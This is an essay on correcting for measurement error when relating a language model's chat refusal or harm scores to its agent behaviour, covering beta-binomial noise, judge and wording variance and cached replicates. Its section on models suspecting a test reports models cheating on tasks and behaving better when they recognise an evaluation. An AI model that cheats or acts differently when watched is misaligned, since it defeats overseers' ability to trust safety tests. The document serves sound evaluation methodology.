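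The interval for a corrected slope can reveal the problem even when the estimate looks reasonable. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that Fieller's interval is finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. In the formula from the previous section, this requires f₂ to be positive. Otherwise the interval excludes only a limited range of slopes, or none at all. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap always give finite intervals, so theirs can be far too narrow here. A bootstrap interval many times wider than the delta-method one, as in the lean-mass example, suggests that λ came close to zero in some resamples.

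An evaluator with enough replicates can also swap the replicates used to estimate the reliability with those used to estimate the slope or correlation. When Li and Ni did this with all 50,000 images, the 12 possible arrangements gave corrected correlations within 0.09 of one another. If the corrected value changes several-fold, or depends on whether a handful of items are included, the evaluator needs more items or a more reliable score before correcting.

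## When the noise depends on the item

The classical error model gives every item the same error variance, but the error variance of a compliance rate depends on the rate itself. If a model complies with a request with probability p, a single draw has a noise variance of p(1 − p), like any pass/fail score, and the fraction of K independent draws that comply has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. With five draws, this is 0.05 for a request that the model grants half the time, 0.018 at a rate of 10% and 0.002 at 1%. At a rate of exactly 0 or 1, there is no noise. The same is true of refusal rates, and noise also disappears at the ends of any score with a floor and a ceiling, because a request can average 0 out of 10 for harm, for example, only if every draw scores 0.

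### Why the straight-line correction still works

The attenuated slope is still βλ when the noise variance differs between items, with the average error variance in λ. The derivation requires the noise to have zero covariance with both the target value and the outcome. The first condition holds because an item's target value is its own average over draws, so the noise averages to zero for every item, whatever its variance. The second then holds too, provided that the noise is unrelated to the outcome once the target value is fixed.

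The mean square within items already averages the noise variance over items, and Nab and Groenwold describe the same averaging over individuals for medical measurements. In the invented case, if the sampling variance per draw were 1 for half the requests and 5 for the other half, the average would still be 3 and the corrected slope at these wordings would still be 0.48. The average has to cover the same kind of items as the regression, which is another reason to choose the repeated subset at random.

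The errors would not average to zero if the evaluator wanted to measure something that the scale cuts off. *Generalized Linear Models with Covariate Measurement Error and Zero-Inflated Surrogates* (Wang, Tapsoba and colleagues, 2024) simulated readings that are set to zero whenever they would have been negative. Ordinary regression calibration was then not much better than no correction, even when fitting a straight line. A harm score with a minimum of 0 has this problem only if the target is a severity that extends below that minimum, and not if the target is the average score itself.

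### A worked example with compliance rates

Suppose the evaluator labels each chat response as compliance or refusal and takes five draws per request. Suppose also that the true rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family for numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters a = 0.3 and b = 1.2. The average rate is 0.2, and most requests are close to zero. The two variances are

variance of true rates = ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)) = 0.064

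average noise per draw = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)) = 0.096

so λ = 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.096/5) = 0.769. The expected true rate of a request that complied k times in K draws is

(a + k) / (a + b + K) = (0.3 + k) / 6.5

The calibrated rate is 0.046 for zero compliances in five samples and 0.815 for five in five. Each extra compliance raises the observed rate by 0.2 and the calibrated rate by 0.154, so the calibrated rate is a straight line in the observed rate with slope λ = 0.769, even though the noise is far from constant. If agent harm truly rises by 0.60 points for every 10 percentage points of compliance, the evaluator measures a rise of 0.46, and dividing by 0.769 recovers 0.60.

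The sum a + b works like a number of imaginary draws at the average rate, because λ equals K/(K + a + b). Wang found that a Beta distribution with a + b = 1 fits models' accuracies on individual questions well. If so, a single draw has a reliability of 1/2 and five draws have 5/6, whatever the model's overall accuracy. Wang tested only benchmarks of correctness, so an evaluator of refusals should estimate a and b from the data. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for each model on 57 maths problems, by choosing the a and b that maximise the sum over problems of

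log B(a + k, b + K − k) − log B(a, b)

where B is the beta function.

In the worked example, the model never complies in five draws for 57% of requests. Nearly half of these requests have a true compliance rate below 1%, but 15% have a rate above 10%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that, for several models, a large majority of prompts had no failures in three samples. A prompt with a 10% failure rate would produce no failures in three independent samples 73% of the time.

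### When some rates are exactly zero

The straight line depends on the Beta distribution. Suppose instead that the model never complies with half the requests, and that the rates for the other half follow a Beta distribution with a = 1.6 and b = 2.4. The mean, the variance of true rates and the average noise are the same as before, so λ is still 0.769, but the expected true rates are different.

| Compliances in five draws | Expected rate, single Beta | Expected rate, half the requests at exactly zero |
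|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.511 |
| 4 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.733 |

If the model complies with a request even once, that request is not in the group it always refuses, so the expected rate jumps between 0 and 1 compliances and then climbs slowly. A cluster of requests with a rate of exactly 1 would cause a similar jump at the top. The best straight line through the last column is still the middle column, and dividing the slope by 0.769 still gives the right answer. But a plot of agent harm against the observed rate would bend, and an evaluator could easily mistake the bend for a real effect that levels off.

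Real refusal rates do cluster near 0 and 1. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked models to produce rhetorical fallacies such as personal attacks, and ran each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt five times. GPT-5.5 refused in none of the five runs for 44.1% of the combinations and in all five for 48.4%. These results don't prove that any rate is exactly 0 or 1, because a request with a 1% refusal rate produces no refusals in five runs 95% of the time.

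Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty with foods that many people rarely or never eat. They sometimes use a two-part calibration, which models whether a person eats the food separately from how much they eat. This calibration is easy to get wrong. In *Use of Two-Part Regression Calibration Model to Correct for Measurement Error*, the corrected log hazard ratio for root vegetables was −0.265 or −0.479 depending on the covariates in the calibration, and one version gave a smaller estimate than no correction.

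### Where the average error variance is not enough

Keogh and White warn that error whose variance depends on the true value can bias an estimate in any direction. Their warning covers outcome models in general, and their paper is mainly about logistic regression. The warning is compatible with the derivation above, where the slope can only shrink, because that derivation covers only a straight line on the original scale. Several common analyses use a different scale, so the derivation doesn't apply to them.

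Taking the log-odds of each observed rate introduces an error that depends on the true rate. The log-odds of 0 out of 5 is minus infinity, so analysts often add half a count to both outcomes, which gives log(0.5/5.5) = −2.4. A request with a true rate of 1% has a log-odds of −4.6, but its adjusted value averages −2.3 over sets of five draws. At a true rate of 10%, the log-odds is −2.2 and the adjusted value averages −1.8. The gap between the two requests therefore shrinks from 2.4 to about 0.5. The error no longer averages to zero, and comparing new sets of five draws would not reveal this because every set has the same bias.

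A threshold causes a different problem. An evaluator might label a request "harmful" when most of its five draws comply, then compare the agent scores of the two groups. In the worked example, requests with true rates above one half have agent scores 3.6 points higher than the rest, but the difference between the labelled groups is 3.1. The label is wrong for 28% of the requests marked harmful and 4% of the others. The usual correction for wrong labels divides by 1 − 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.68, which gives about 4.5, or 26% too much, because the mislabelled requests are mostly close to one half and their agent scores are less extreme than the correction assumes. Keogh and White show more generally that cutting a noisy score into categories makes its errors depend on the outcome, even if the original noise did not.

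Taking a majority vote also changes the quantity being estimated. Wang notes that voting shifts the expected score, whereas averaging over draws does not. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, a five-draw vote will come out as compliance 16% of the time. That figure approaches zero as the number of draws increases, so the vote becomes very stable but no longer reflects the 30% compliance rate.

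Curved relationships fail too, even when the calibrated rates are right. Suppose agent harm depends only on the square of the compliance rate. If m is a request's calibrated rate, the expected square of its true rate is

m² + m(1 − m)/7.5 = 0.867m² + 0.133m

so a regression on m and m² finds a linear effect that does not exist and understates the curved one. With normally distributed rates and constant noise, the extra term would be the same for every request and would affect only the intercept. The evaluator can fix this by calibrating the square directly, which means using the whole expression in place of m².

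The mistake can be large when we estimate the chance that a user who keeps retrying will eventually succeed. For a request with no compliances in five draws, putting the calibrated rate of 0.046 into 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ gives a 61% chance of at least one compliance in the next 20 tries. The correct figure is 36%, which comes from averaging that formula over all the rates the request might have, as *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* does for maths problems.

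For logistic outcome models, the bias is often modest. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a version of regression calibration adapted to readings cut off at zero had very little bias when a one-unit increase in the predictor doubled the odds of the outcome. The bias was larger when the same increase tripled the odds.

An average error variance also fails when the evaluator wants separate slopes for groups with different rates. Suppose the true rates for cybercrime requests have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, and those for fraud requests have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0075. With five draws per request, the error variances are 0.04 and 0.008. If the evaluator uses their average, 0.024, for both groups, the corrected slope for cybercrime is 24% too small, and the estimated variance of the true rates for fraud is negative.

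The differences between models can be even larger. Kanke's reported counts imply an ICC of about 0.93 for a single run of GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 1.6% of the combinations once in five runs and never refused the rest, so its ICC is about zero. The two models' average noise variance is three times the total variance of DeepSeek's scores.

Evaluators pool noise across models because separate estimates are rough. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of counting in images, ran 18 combinations of model and condition three times each and used a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points for all of them. The separate standard deviations ranged from 0.19 to 2.47. If all 18 combinations were equally noisy, three runs each would produce values from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 by chance, so chance could explain the lowest values. Kimi K3's 2.47 is too high to be chance. With the pooled standard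 deviation, a gap of 1.9 points is enough to tell two runs apart, but with Kimi K3's own, the gap would have to be nearly 7 points.

### How refusals vary in practice

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Larsen's study of 876 harmful prompts, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Larsen measured each prompt's stability as the share of its 20 responses that had the most common label. Within every model, prompts with higher compliance rates tended to have lower stability, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70.

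Larsen takes this as a sign that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests, but the pattern is partly arithmetic. The models refused 79 to 93% of the time, so a higher compliance rate usually meant one closer to a half, where the variance, p(1 − p), is largest. The results by topic fit this explanation. Copyright requests had a compliance rate of 45.9%, and on average only 57% of the responses to a request shared the most common label, compared with 99% for self-harm requests.

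The share of prompts that change label also depends on the labels used. With Larsen's three labels, it averaged 24.9%. With two labels, the share fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

Some of the changes came from the judge. Larsen compared pairs of responses that were character-for-character identical and found that the judge labelled them differently in 0.44% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B. This random relabelling needs no special treatment if the judge scores each draw afresh, because p is then the probability that a draw is labelled as compliance. Repeated draws would not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, because the draws would agree.

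Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using plain requests without jailbreaks. Larger models may well give more consistent results. At temperature 1, GPT-5.5 gave mixed results in 7.5% of Kanke's combinations, compared with 13 to 24% of prompts for Larsen's models with the same number of runs, although the requests and labels were different. Larsen's percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for other models, but the formula p(1 − p)/K still applies because it assumes only independent draws with a fixed probability.

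### Checking the spread and modelling it

Keogh and White suggest plotting the standard deviation of each item's replicates against their mean to see whether noise depends on the item. A plot with no trend is consistent with constant noise. With only two or three replicates per item, each standard deviation is a very rough estimate, so it helps to sort the items by mean, divide them into about ten groups and average the variances in each group.

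Li and Ni summarize the plot with one number, the rank correlation between each item's variance and its mean. If that correlation is above 0.5 or below -0.5, their rule for correcting correlations adds a second upper bound on the reliability, computed by resampling items, and divides by the larger of this and the standard bound. This precaution matters more for the uncertainty than for the estimate. In simulations with a rank correlation near 0.74, the standard 90% bound covered the true reliability only 79 to 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the resampled bound.

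A rank correlation between items' scores and their noise can miss the pattern that rates produce. If true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the noise is highest near 0.5 and falls toward both ends, so the correlation is about zero. For single yes-or-no draws, plotting noise against score adds no information either, because an item with an observed rate of f always has a sample variance of f(1 − f) × K/(K − 1). The plot is useful for graded scores and for rates measured at several wordings. If the variance of an item's rates across wordings is well above f(1 − f)/K, the wording adds noise of its own.

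When the spread grows in proportion to the mean, a log transformation can make it constant, but a rate of zero has no logarithm. For rates, modeling the counts directly is better. The beta-binomial model from the worked example suits an evaluator who needs calibrated rates for individual items. A mixed logistic regression, which suits repeated yes-or-no outcomes, gives each item its own baseline log-odds, usually drawn from a normal distribution. It is fitted to the raw draws, which avoids taking the log-odds of an observed rate of zero.

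*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses such a regression for 20 runs of each medical case. It tests whether a condition matters by comparing the model's fit with and without that condition, a method that remains reliable when rates are near 0 or 100%. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) add further layers for groups of related items in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Keller and colleagues also recommend mixed models for benchmarks.

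If the noisy log-odds are the predictor, the evaluator can regress the outcome on each item's expected log-odds given its draws. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true rates across items, because five refusals give almost no information about whether an item's true non-refusal rate is 1% or 0.01%. For a slope on the original scale, the simple average is usually good enough. Li and Ni estimated the reliability of right-or-wrong answers with both ordinary variance components and a beta-binomial model, and the two estimates agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of 15 models.

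## When replicates share an error from the prompt or the judge

In the invented case, three draws of each request at one wording give a corrected slope of 0.48, while the true slope is 0.60. The shortfall comes from an error that all three draws have in common. To see why the correction misses it, split the score of request i at wording v on draw k into its parts:

W_ivk = X_i + s_v + g_iv + e_ivk

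The target value X_i is request i's average score over wordings and draws. The *wording shift* s_v changes every request's score by the same amount, for example because one phrasing makes the model more helpful in general. The *item-by-wording error* g_iv is the rest of the wording's effect, which differs between requests and has a variance of 1. The last term is sampling noise, with a variance of 3 per draw.

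### What draws at one wording leave out

Subtract one draw of a request from another at the same wording:

W_iv1 − W_iv2 = e_iv1 − e_iv2

The target value, the shift and the item-by-wording error all cancel. The mean square within items depends only on such differences, so it measures sampling noise and nothing else. The item means still contain g_iv, and the analysis of variance counts it as a true difference between requests. The evaluator therefore estimates a reliability of

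(var(X) + var(g)) / (var(X) + var(g) + var(e)/K) = 5/6

The slope has actually shrunk by a factor with only var(X) in the numerator, which is 4/6. Dividing the weakened slope by the estimated reliability gives

corrected slope = β var(X) / (var(X) + var(g)) = 0.60 × 4/5 = 0.48

The number of draws, K, has dropped out, which is why even unlimited draws at one wording leave the corrected slope at 0.48.

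### Three draws at three wordings

Suppose the evaluator uses the same three calls per request to draw one sample with each of three wordings. The item-by-wording error then differs between replicates, so averaging reduces its variance to 1/3, and the disagreement between replicates reflects the remaining error.

| | Three draws at one wording | One draw at each of three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the item means | 6 | 5.33 |
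| Mean square within items | 3 | 4 |
| Mean square between items | 18 | 16 |
| Naive slope | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Estimated reliability | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| True attenuation factor | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Corrected slope | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The second design recovers the true slope without extra calls. Its scores are also better, since the naive slope is closer to 0.60. But its estimated reliability is lower, so an evaluator who chose between the designs by estimated reliability would pick the worse one.

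### When a shift common to all items is harmless

The wording shift s_v has not mattered so far because every request received the same wordings. A constant added to every item mean changes neither the variance of the means nor their covariance with the agent scores, so it moves only the intercept of the regression. Similarly, a judge that scores every response 2 points too high raises the average harm score by 2 points but leaves the slope correct.

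Shared shifts can still bias the corrected slope if an evaluator uses the one-way analysis. If the three wordings are standard templates that shift all scores by −1, 0 and +1, the mean square within items rises from 4 to 5. The estimated reliability then falls to 0.69, which makes the corrected slope too high, at 0.65. The two-way analysis gives the correct value of 0.60. If each request instead has its own three paraphrases, the requests share no templates and the one-way analysis is correct.

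A shift also causes problems when it affects only some items. Suppose a random half of the 200 requests use a template that adds 2 points, and each request gets three draws, all with the same wording. The templates add 1 to the variance between requests. The analysis counts all of this added variance as signal, so the corrected slope drops from 0.48 to 0.40. Including the template as a covariate in both regressions would fix this.

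Li and Ni had the same problem when comparing models. They split the 16 combinations of wording and option order into halves and compared each model's accuracy on one half with its own accuracy on the other, so any winner would be false. Their method, which is designed to limit false findings when all models share the same prompts, still produced a false winner in 3.6% of 9,600 splits. Adding more questions would not remove the bias, because it comes from the prompts.

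### Errors that repeats cannot estimate

Keogh and White describe a more general error model, which covers the wording error and several others:

W_ij = ψ + θX_i + ε_ij, with corr(ε_i1, ε_i2) = ρ

Here ψ is a constant shift, θ is a scale factor, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two replicates of one item. Classical error is the special case with ψ = 0, θ = 1 and ρ = 0. In the invented case, the error of a single draw at one wording has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4. Two draws at that wording share the component with variance 1, so ρ is 1/4 = 0.25.

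Keogh and White point out that repeated measurements cannot estimate any of the three parameters. Counting the unknowns shows why. If σ² is the variance of ε, replicates provide three equations:

mean of W = ψ + θ × mean of X

variance of W = θ² var(X) + σ²

covariance of two replicates = θ² var(X) + ρσ²

There are six unknowns: ψ, θ, ρ, σ², and the mean and variance of X. Replicates beyond the second add no new equations.

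The scale factor matters for judges that avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge gives 1 to responses that deserve a 0, 9 to those that deserve a 10, and evenly compressed scores in between. Then ψ is 1 and θ is 0.8. The correction is equivalent to dividing the covariance with the outcome by the covariance between replicates, so with independent errors

corrected slope = θβ var(X) / (θ² var(X)) = β/θ

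With three wordings per request, the corrected slope is 0.60/0.8 = 0.75, which is 25% too high. The naive slope also rises, from 0.45 to 0.56, because the compressed scores cover a narrower range. If the compression affects signal and noise equally, the reliability stays at 0.75, so the evaluator would see nothing suspicious in the replicates.

The slope of 0.75 is correct per point of this judge's scale, but wrong per point of harm as scored by, say, human experts. A correlation has no units, so compression does not affect it.

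### Food diaries and biomarkers

Nutrition researchers faced this problem with food diaries. They had typically assumed that a diary contains only random error, which a second diary would reveal. A few nutrients can be checked independently because the body excretes them in measurable amounts. Keogh and White cite a study in Norfolk, England, that compared seven-day diaries with urine samples and estimated the parameters of the general model.

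| Nutrient | Scale factor θ | Correlation between errors ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Potassium | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Sodium | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Two diaries by the same person shared more than half of their error variance. Someone who forgets to record snacks in one diary probably forgets them in the next. Differences between the same person's diaries therefore revealed only 42 to 48% of the error variance, and the rest looked like real differences in diet between people. The scale factors below 1 mean that the diaries also understated how much people's diets differ.

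Repeated samples from a language model given the same prompt wording can share an error, as can diaries kept by the same person. In the invented example, differences between the samples reflect three quarters of the error variance.

### A sensitivity analysis

Biomarkers exist for very few nutrients, and they cost too much for large studies. For other nutrients, Keogh and White recommend repeating the correction with a range of plausible values for θ and ρ. Let λ* be the coefficient from regressing one replicate on another, which is the usual estimate of λ. Solving the equations for the variance and covariance gives

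λ = (λ* − ρ) / (θ(1 − ρ))

The shift ψ does not appear, so the evaluator does not have to guess it. Keogh and White applied the analysis to their study of fibre and bowel cancer, where the uncorrected log odds ratio was −0.193. They took their range of values from the urine study, though the nutrients in that study did not include fibre.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | −0.286 | −0.549 |
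| θ = 0.75 | −0.215 | −0.411 |
| θ = 0.5 | −0.143 | −0.274 |

Correlated errors strengthen the corrected association, while compression weakens it. With both at 0.5, the effects nearly cancel, giving −0.274 compared with −0.286 from the ordinary correction. All six 95% intervals exclude zero, but the strongest estimate is nearly four times the weakest. The ordinary correction's interval, −0.490 to −0.082, does not include the estimate of −0.549.

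An evaluator with draws at only one wording can do the same. In the invented case, the naive slope for a single draw is 0.30 and λ* is 0.625.

| ρ | Corrected slope if θ = 1 | Corrected slope if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

For a claim about all wordings, the true value of ρ is 0.25, which recovers the slope of 0.60. In the earlier example, one judge's reading of particular requests contributes a variance of 1. If the claim also covers all judges, that variance counts as shared error, so ρ is 0.40 and the corrected slope is 0.80. The corrected slope climbs steeply as ρ rises further, and at 0.625 the formula divides by zero because shared error could then explain all the agreement between draws.

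Even without knowing ρ, an evaluator can conclude that the slope is at least 0.48, provided the judge does not compress the scale and the shared error is unrelated to the agent scores. Anyone who borrows a value of ρ should check how many draws it refers to. At one wording, a ρ of 0.25 for single draws becomes 0.5 for three-draw means, because averaging reduces the sampling noise but not the shared error. When several scores are noisy, each needs its own assumed values, and Keogh and White warn that the analysis soon becomes impractical.

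### Judges and wordings in a safety benchmark

Evaluators can measure how much each source contributes instead of guessing. Messing did this for the average verdict on AILuminate. The 141 items are responses from four models to 36 prompts. Three judge models rated each response safe or unsafe under several versions of their instructions.

| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark mean |
|---|---|
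| Judge (some are harsher overall) | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge (judges disagree about particular items) | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge (a rewording affects judges differently) | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

Because the responses are fixed, the wordings here must be those of the judge's instructions, not the harmful requests. The tiny share for wording may be consistent with the large effect Zhang found from rewording a judge's instructions, because Zhang used only one judge model. If a rewording makes one judge harsher and another milder, its effect falls under the wording-by-judge interaction and largely disappears from the average over judges.

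The 43.8% is a rough estimate because it comes from only three judges. The finding that judges account for most of the variance is more robust, since the three judge-related terms made up 73% of it with the full panel and 68 to 83% when Messing dropped any one judge.

A naive standard error uses only the spread of item scores and the number of items, so it leaves out variation from the judge and the wording. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, it was 53 to 70% too small, so the proper intervals were two to three times as wide as the naive ones. The problem gets worse with larger samples. Messing simulated intervals based on one judge and one wording for matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 the nominal 95% intervals contained the panel's average only 78% of the time.

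Some leaderboards report intervals that include only the variation between reruns, which can make them even narrower. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, the published intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variance from differences between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Why a small share for the mean can be large for an item

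The AILuminate shares refer to the benchmark mean and shouldn't be applied to a slope. The largest, overall harshness, shifts all items equally, so it has no effect on the slope if one judge scores everything. Disagreement about particular items does weaken a slope, and its 16.7% share understates it. Both item terms in the table shrink as items are added, but the item-by-judge term also shrinks with the number of judges averaged. For a single judge, the item-by-judge variance is therefore at least 16.7/20.8, or 80%, of the variance between items in a category. Within a category, one judge's verdicts would have a reliability of at most about 0.56 as a measure of the average verdict across judges, before counting sampling noise.

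Li and Ni found that a single prompt configuration measures a question's difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65, which seems to conflict with a wording share below 0.5%. The results differ partly because Li and Ni varied the prompt of the model under test and the order of the answer options. But the same contrast appears within their data for one model. Across 32 configurations, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy varied by only 1.1 percentage points around 96.2%, while the reliability for individual questions was 0.65.

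These figures imply that the model gets about 90 of the 2,365 questions wrong under any one configuration. Under another, it would get roughly 30 of those right and 30 different questions wrong, so the total would stay about the same. An evaluator who reports accuracy could reasonably ignore the choice of configuration, but if an evaluator used the list of 90 missed questions to predict something else, a third of that list would be noise. Averaging over three configurations would raise the reliability from 0.65 to about 0.85.

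### Finding the source with a crossed pilot

In a *crossed* pilot, every item in a subset gets every combination of the settings under study. Suppose the evaluator takes 50 of the 200 requests and collects two draws per request at each of three wordings, for 300 calls. A two-way analysis of variance gives three mean squares.

| Mean square | Average value | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Between draws at the same wording | var(e) | 3 |
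| Item-by-wording | var(e) + 2 var(g) | 5 |
| Between items | var(e) + 2 var(g) + 6 var(X) | 29 |

From the table, var(e) is 3, var(g) is (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and var(X) is (29 − 5)/6 = 4. The evaluator can therefore estimate ρ from the pilot as 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, instead of assuming it as in the sensitivity analysis, and use it to correct scores already collected with one wording.

Fifty requests are too few for an accurate correction, however, so a pilot this small is better suited to planning. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate of var(g) has a standard error of 0.4, and its 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.8 gives corrected slopes from 0.50 to 0.75. Running the same design on all 200 requests would narrow the range of slopes to about 0.55 to 0.67.

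Suppose the claim covers judges as well as wordings, so that the target values have a variance of 3 and the item-by-judge error has a variance of 1. The evaluator can use these variances to work out what each way of allocating calls would achieve.

| Plan for each request | λ |
|---|---|
| Three draws at one wording, one judge | 0.50 |
| Twelve draws at one wording, one judge | 0.57 |
| Three draws at three wordings, one judge | 0.56 |
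| Three draws at three wordings, a different judge for each | 0.64 |

The last plan, which uses a different wording and judge for each of its three calls, does better than twelve calls with the same wording and judge. Its disagreement between replicates reflects all the error, so the ordinary correction recovers the slope of 0.80. Every request should get the same three pairings of wording and judge, so that the shifts they cause are common to all requests. The plan cannot separate the sources of error, so a crossed pilot should come first.

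Messing recommends testing every combination of the settings that will vary in use, starting with a broad set of plausible judges. One or two settings usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge. For the AILuminate mean, using three judges with three wordings each cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many judge calls as a single judge and wording. Increasing this to five wordings per judge, with eight repeats of each, cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the single judge and wording.

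The results depend heavily on which wordings are in the pilot. In a test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, four wordings together explained 2.7% of the variance of the mean. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. If Messing had kept this wording and marked those responses wrong, the wordings' share would have been 70%. Comparing the average score for each wording would reveal such a problem before it is counted in the error variance.

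Results from a pilot on one model may not apply to another, even one of the same size and family. Li and Ni found that prompt wording explained 71% of the variation in accuracy across configurations for Qwen2-0.5B but 19% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose accuracy depended mostly on the number of examples.

### Replicates that are near copies

In the extreme case, a replicate copies the first score and shares all of its error. An evaluator who reran each request at temperature zero and got identical scores would estimate a reliability of 1, so the correction would change nothing.

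As Messing notes, temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. The model may have been almost as likely to give a different answer, and in a long chain of reasoning an early word choice can determine everything after it. If the target is the average score under ordinary sampling, the score of the single output at temperature zero differs from it by an error that every rerun repeats. If that error were as large as a random draw's, the naive and corrected slopes in the invented example would both be 0.30.

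Reruns at temperature zero are often nearly identical, but a few labels still change, as in Larsen's tests. This disagreement reflects small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware or service, so we can learn little from it about how else the model might have answered.

Some evaluation software caches responses and reuses them when a request is repeated, which can produce copies at any temperature. If the third draw of every request is a copy of the second, the mean square within items falls from 3 to 2 and the estimated reliability rises to 0.90, even though the mean of the three scores is noisier than before. The naive slope is 0.36 and the corrected slope is 0.40, compared with 0.48 for three real draws. A quick check is to count the responses that match character for character. Short stock refusals can match by chance, but long answers sampled at temperature 1 rarely should.

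Draws from a single session can also share an error even if they aren't copies. If the provider's system prompt or model version was unusual that day, all the draws reflect it. When a claim is meant to hold over time, the evaluator can spread the replicates over several days and run every request on each day. An overall shift between days then affects all requests, while changes that affect only particular requests show up as disagreement among their replicates. Three separate calls are better than asking for three answers in one conversation, because in a conversation the model sees its earlier answers when it writes the next.

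### A model that suspects a test

The test itself can also cause shared error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes *evaluation awareness*, in which models recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour as a result. If every draw contains the same signs of a test, this change can affect all the draws.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Repeated runs of Fable 5.2 with only one of the two prompts would have given a consistent rate, with no sign that the other prompt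 gave a very different one.

The effect on a slope depends on how suspicion changes the scores. If suspicion lowers every request's chat score by the same amount, the slope does not change. If it shrinks them all by the same proportion, it acts like a judge that compresses the scale. A fall from 34% to 7% corresponds to a θ of about 0.2. If the agent scores did not change, the corrected slope would then be about five times the slope for an unsuspecting model.

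A model can also suspect that only some requests are tests, for reasons unrelated to how harmful its answers would otherwise be. Suppose that half the requests look like tests and their scores each drop by 2 points as a result. This adds a shared error with a variance of 1, and the corrected slope is 0.48 instead of 0.60 even with three wordings per request. Rewording a request does not help if every version looks equally artificial. Suspicion acts as ordinary noise only if it varies between replicates.

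There is some evidence on how often evaluation awareness affects a model's choices, but little on how much it changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis, treating the situation as a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The direction of the effect is clearer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that, in experiments that manipulate awareness, removing it makes covert harmful behaviour more frequent and adding it makes such behaviour less frequent.

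Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this check is probably becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining. Evaluators can instead run a random subset of requests in both the usual format and a realistic imitation of ordinary use, to vary the signs of a test. AISI has built a tool that simulates such settings for alignment tests. If the scores of all requests differ by about the same amount between the two formats, this error does not distort the slope. If the differences vary from request to request, the format belongs among the settings that change between replicates.

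## When predictor and outcome share an error

The corrections so far assume that the noise in a request's chat score is unrelated to its agent score. This assumption easily fails, for example when the evaluator gives the agent each request in the same words as in chat. If the wording of one request happens to sound innocent, the model may be too compliant in both settings, making both scores too high. The regression can't distinguish this shared error from a real relationship between chat harm and agent harm, and correcting for noise makes the mistake larger.

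### How the correction magnifies a shared error

Let the measured agent score be Y + u, where u is its error, while the chat score is still W = X + e. If neither error is related to the true values, then

cov(Y + u, X + e) = β var(X) + cov(u, e)

Dividing by var(W) gives the naive slope, and dividing again by λ gives the corrected one. Since λ var(W) equals var(X),

naive slope = βλ + cov(u, e) / var(W)

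corrected slope = β + cov(u, e) / var(X)

In the invented case, the wording adds an error with a variance of 1 to the chat score. Suppose a wording that raises a request's chat score by 1 point also raises its agent score by 0.6 points. The error covariance is then 0.6, and the naive slope rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Dividing by the correct reliability of 0.667 gives 0.75, although the true slope is 0.60. If average chat harm were unrelated to average agent harm, the naive slope would be 0.10 and the corrected slope 0.15.

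A test of whether the slope is zero is valid under classical error but not when the predictor and outcome share an error. If the agent scores have a variance of 4, the false slope of 0.10 is 1.7 standard errors from zero with 200 requests and 5.5 with 2,000.

Two mistakes can also cancel. An evaluator who has draws from only one wording would divide 0.50 by 0.833 and get 0.60, the right answer, because the correction happens to be too small by the amount that offsets the shared error. With no true relationship, the same calculation gives 0.12 instead of zero.

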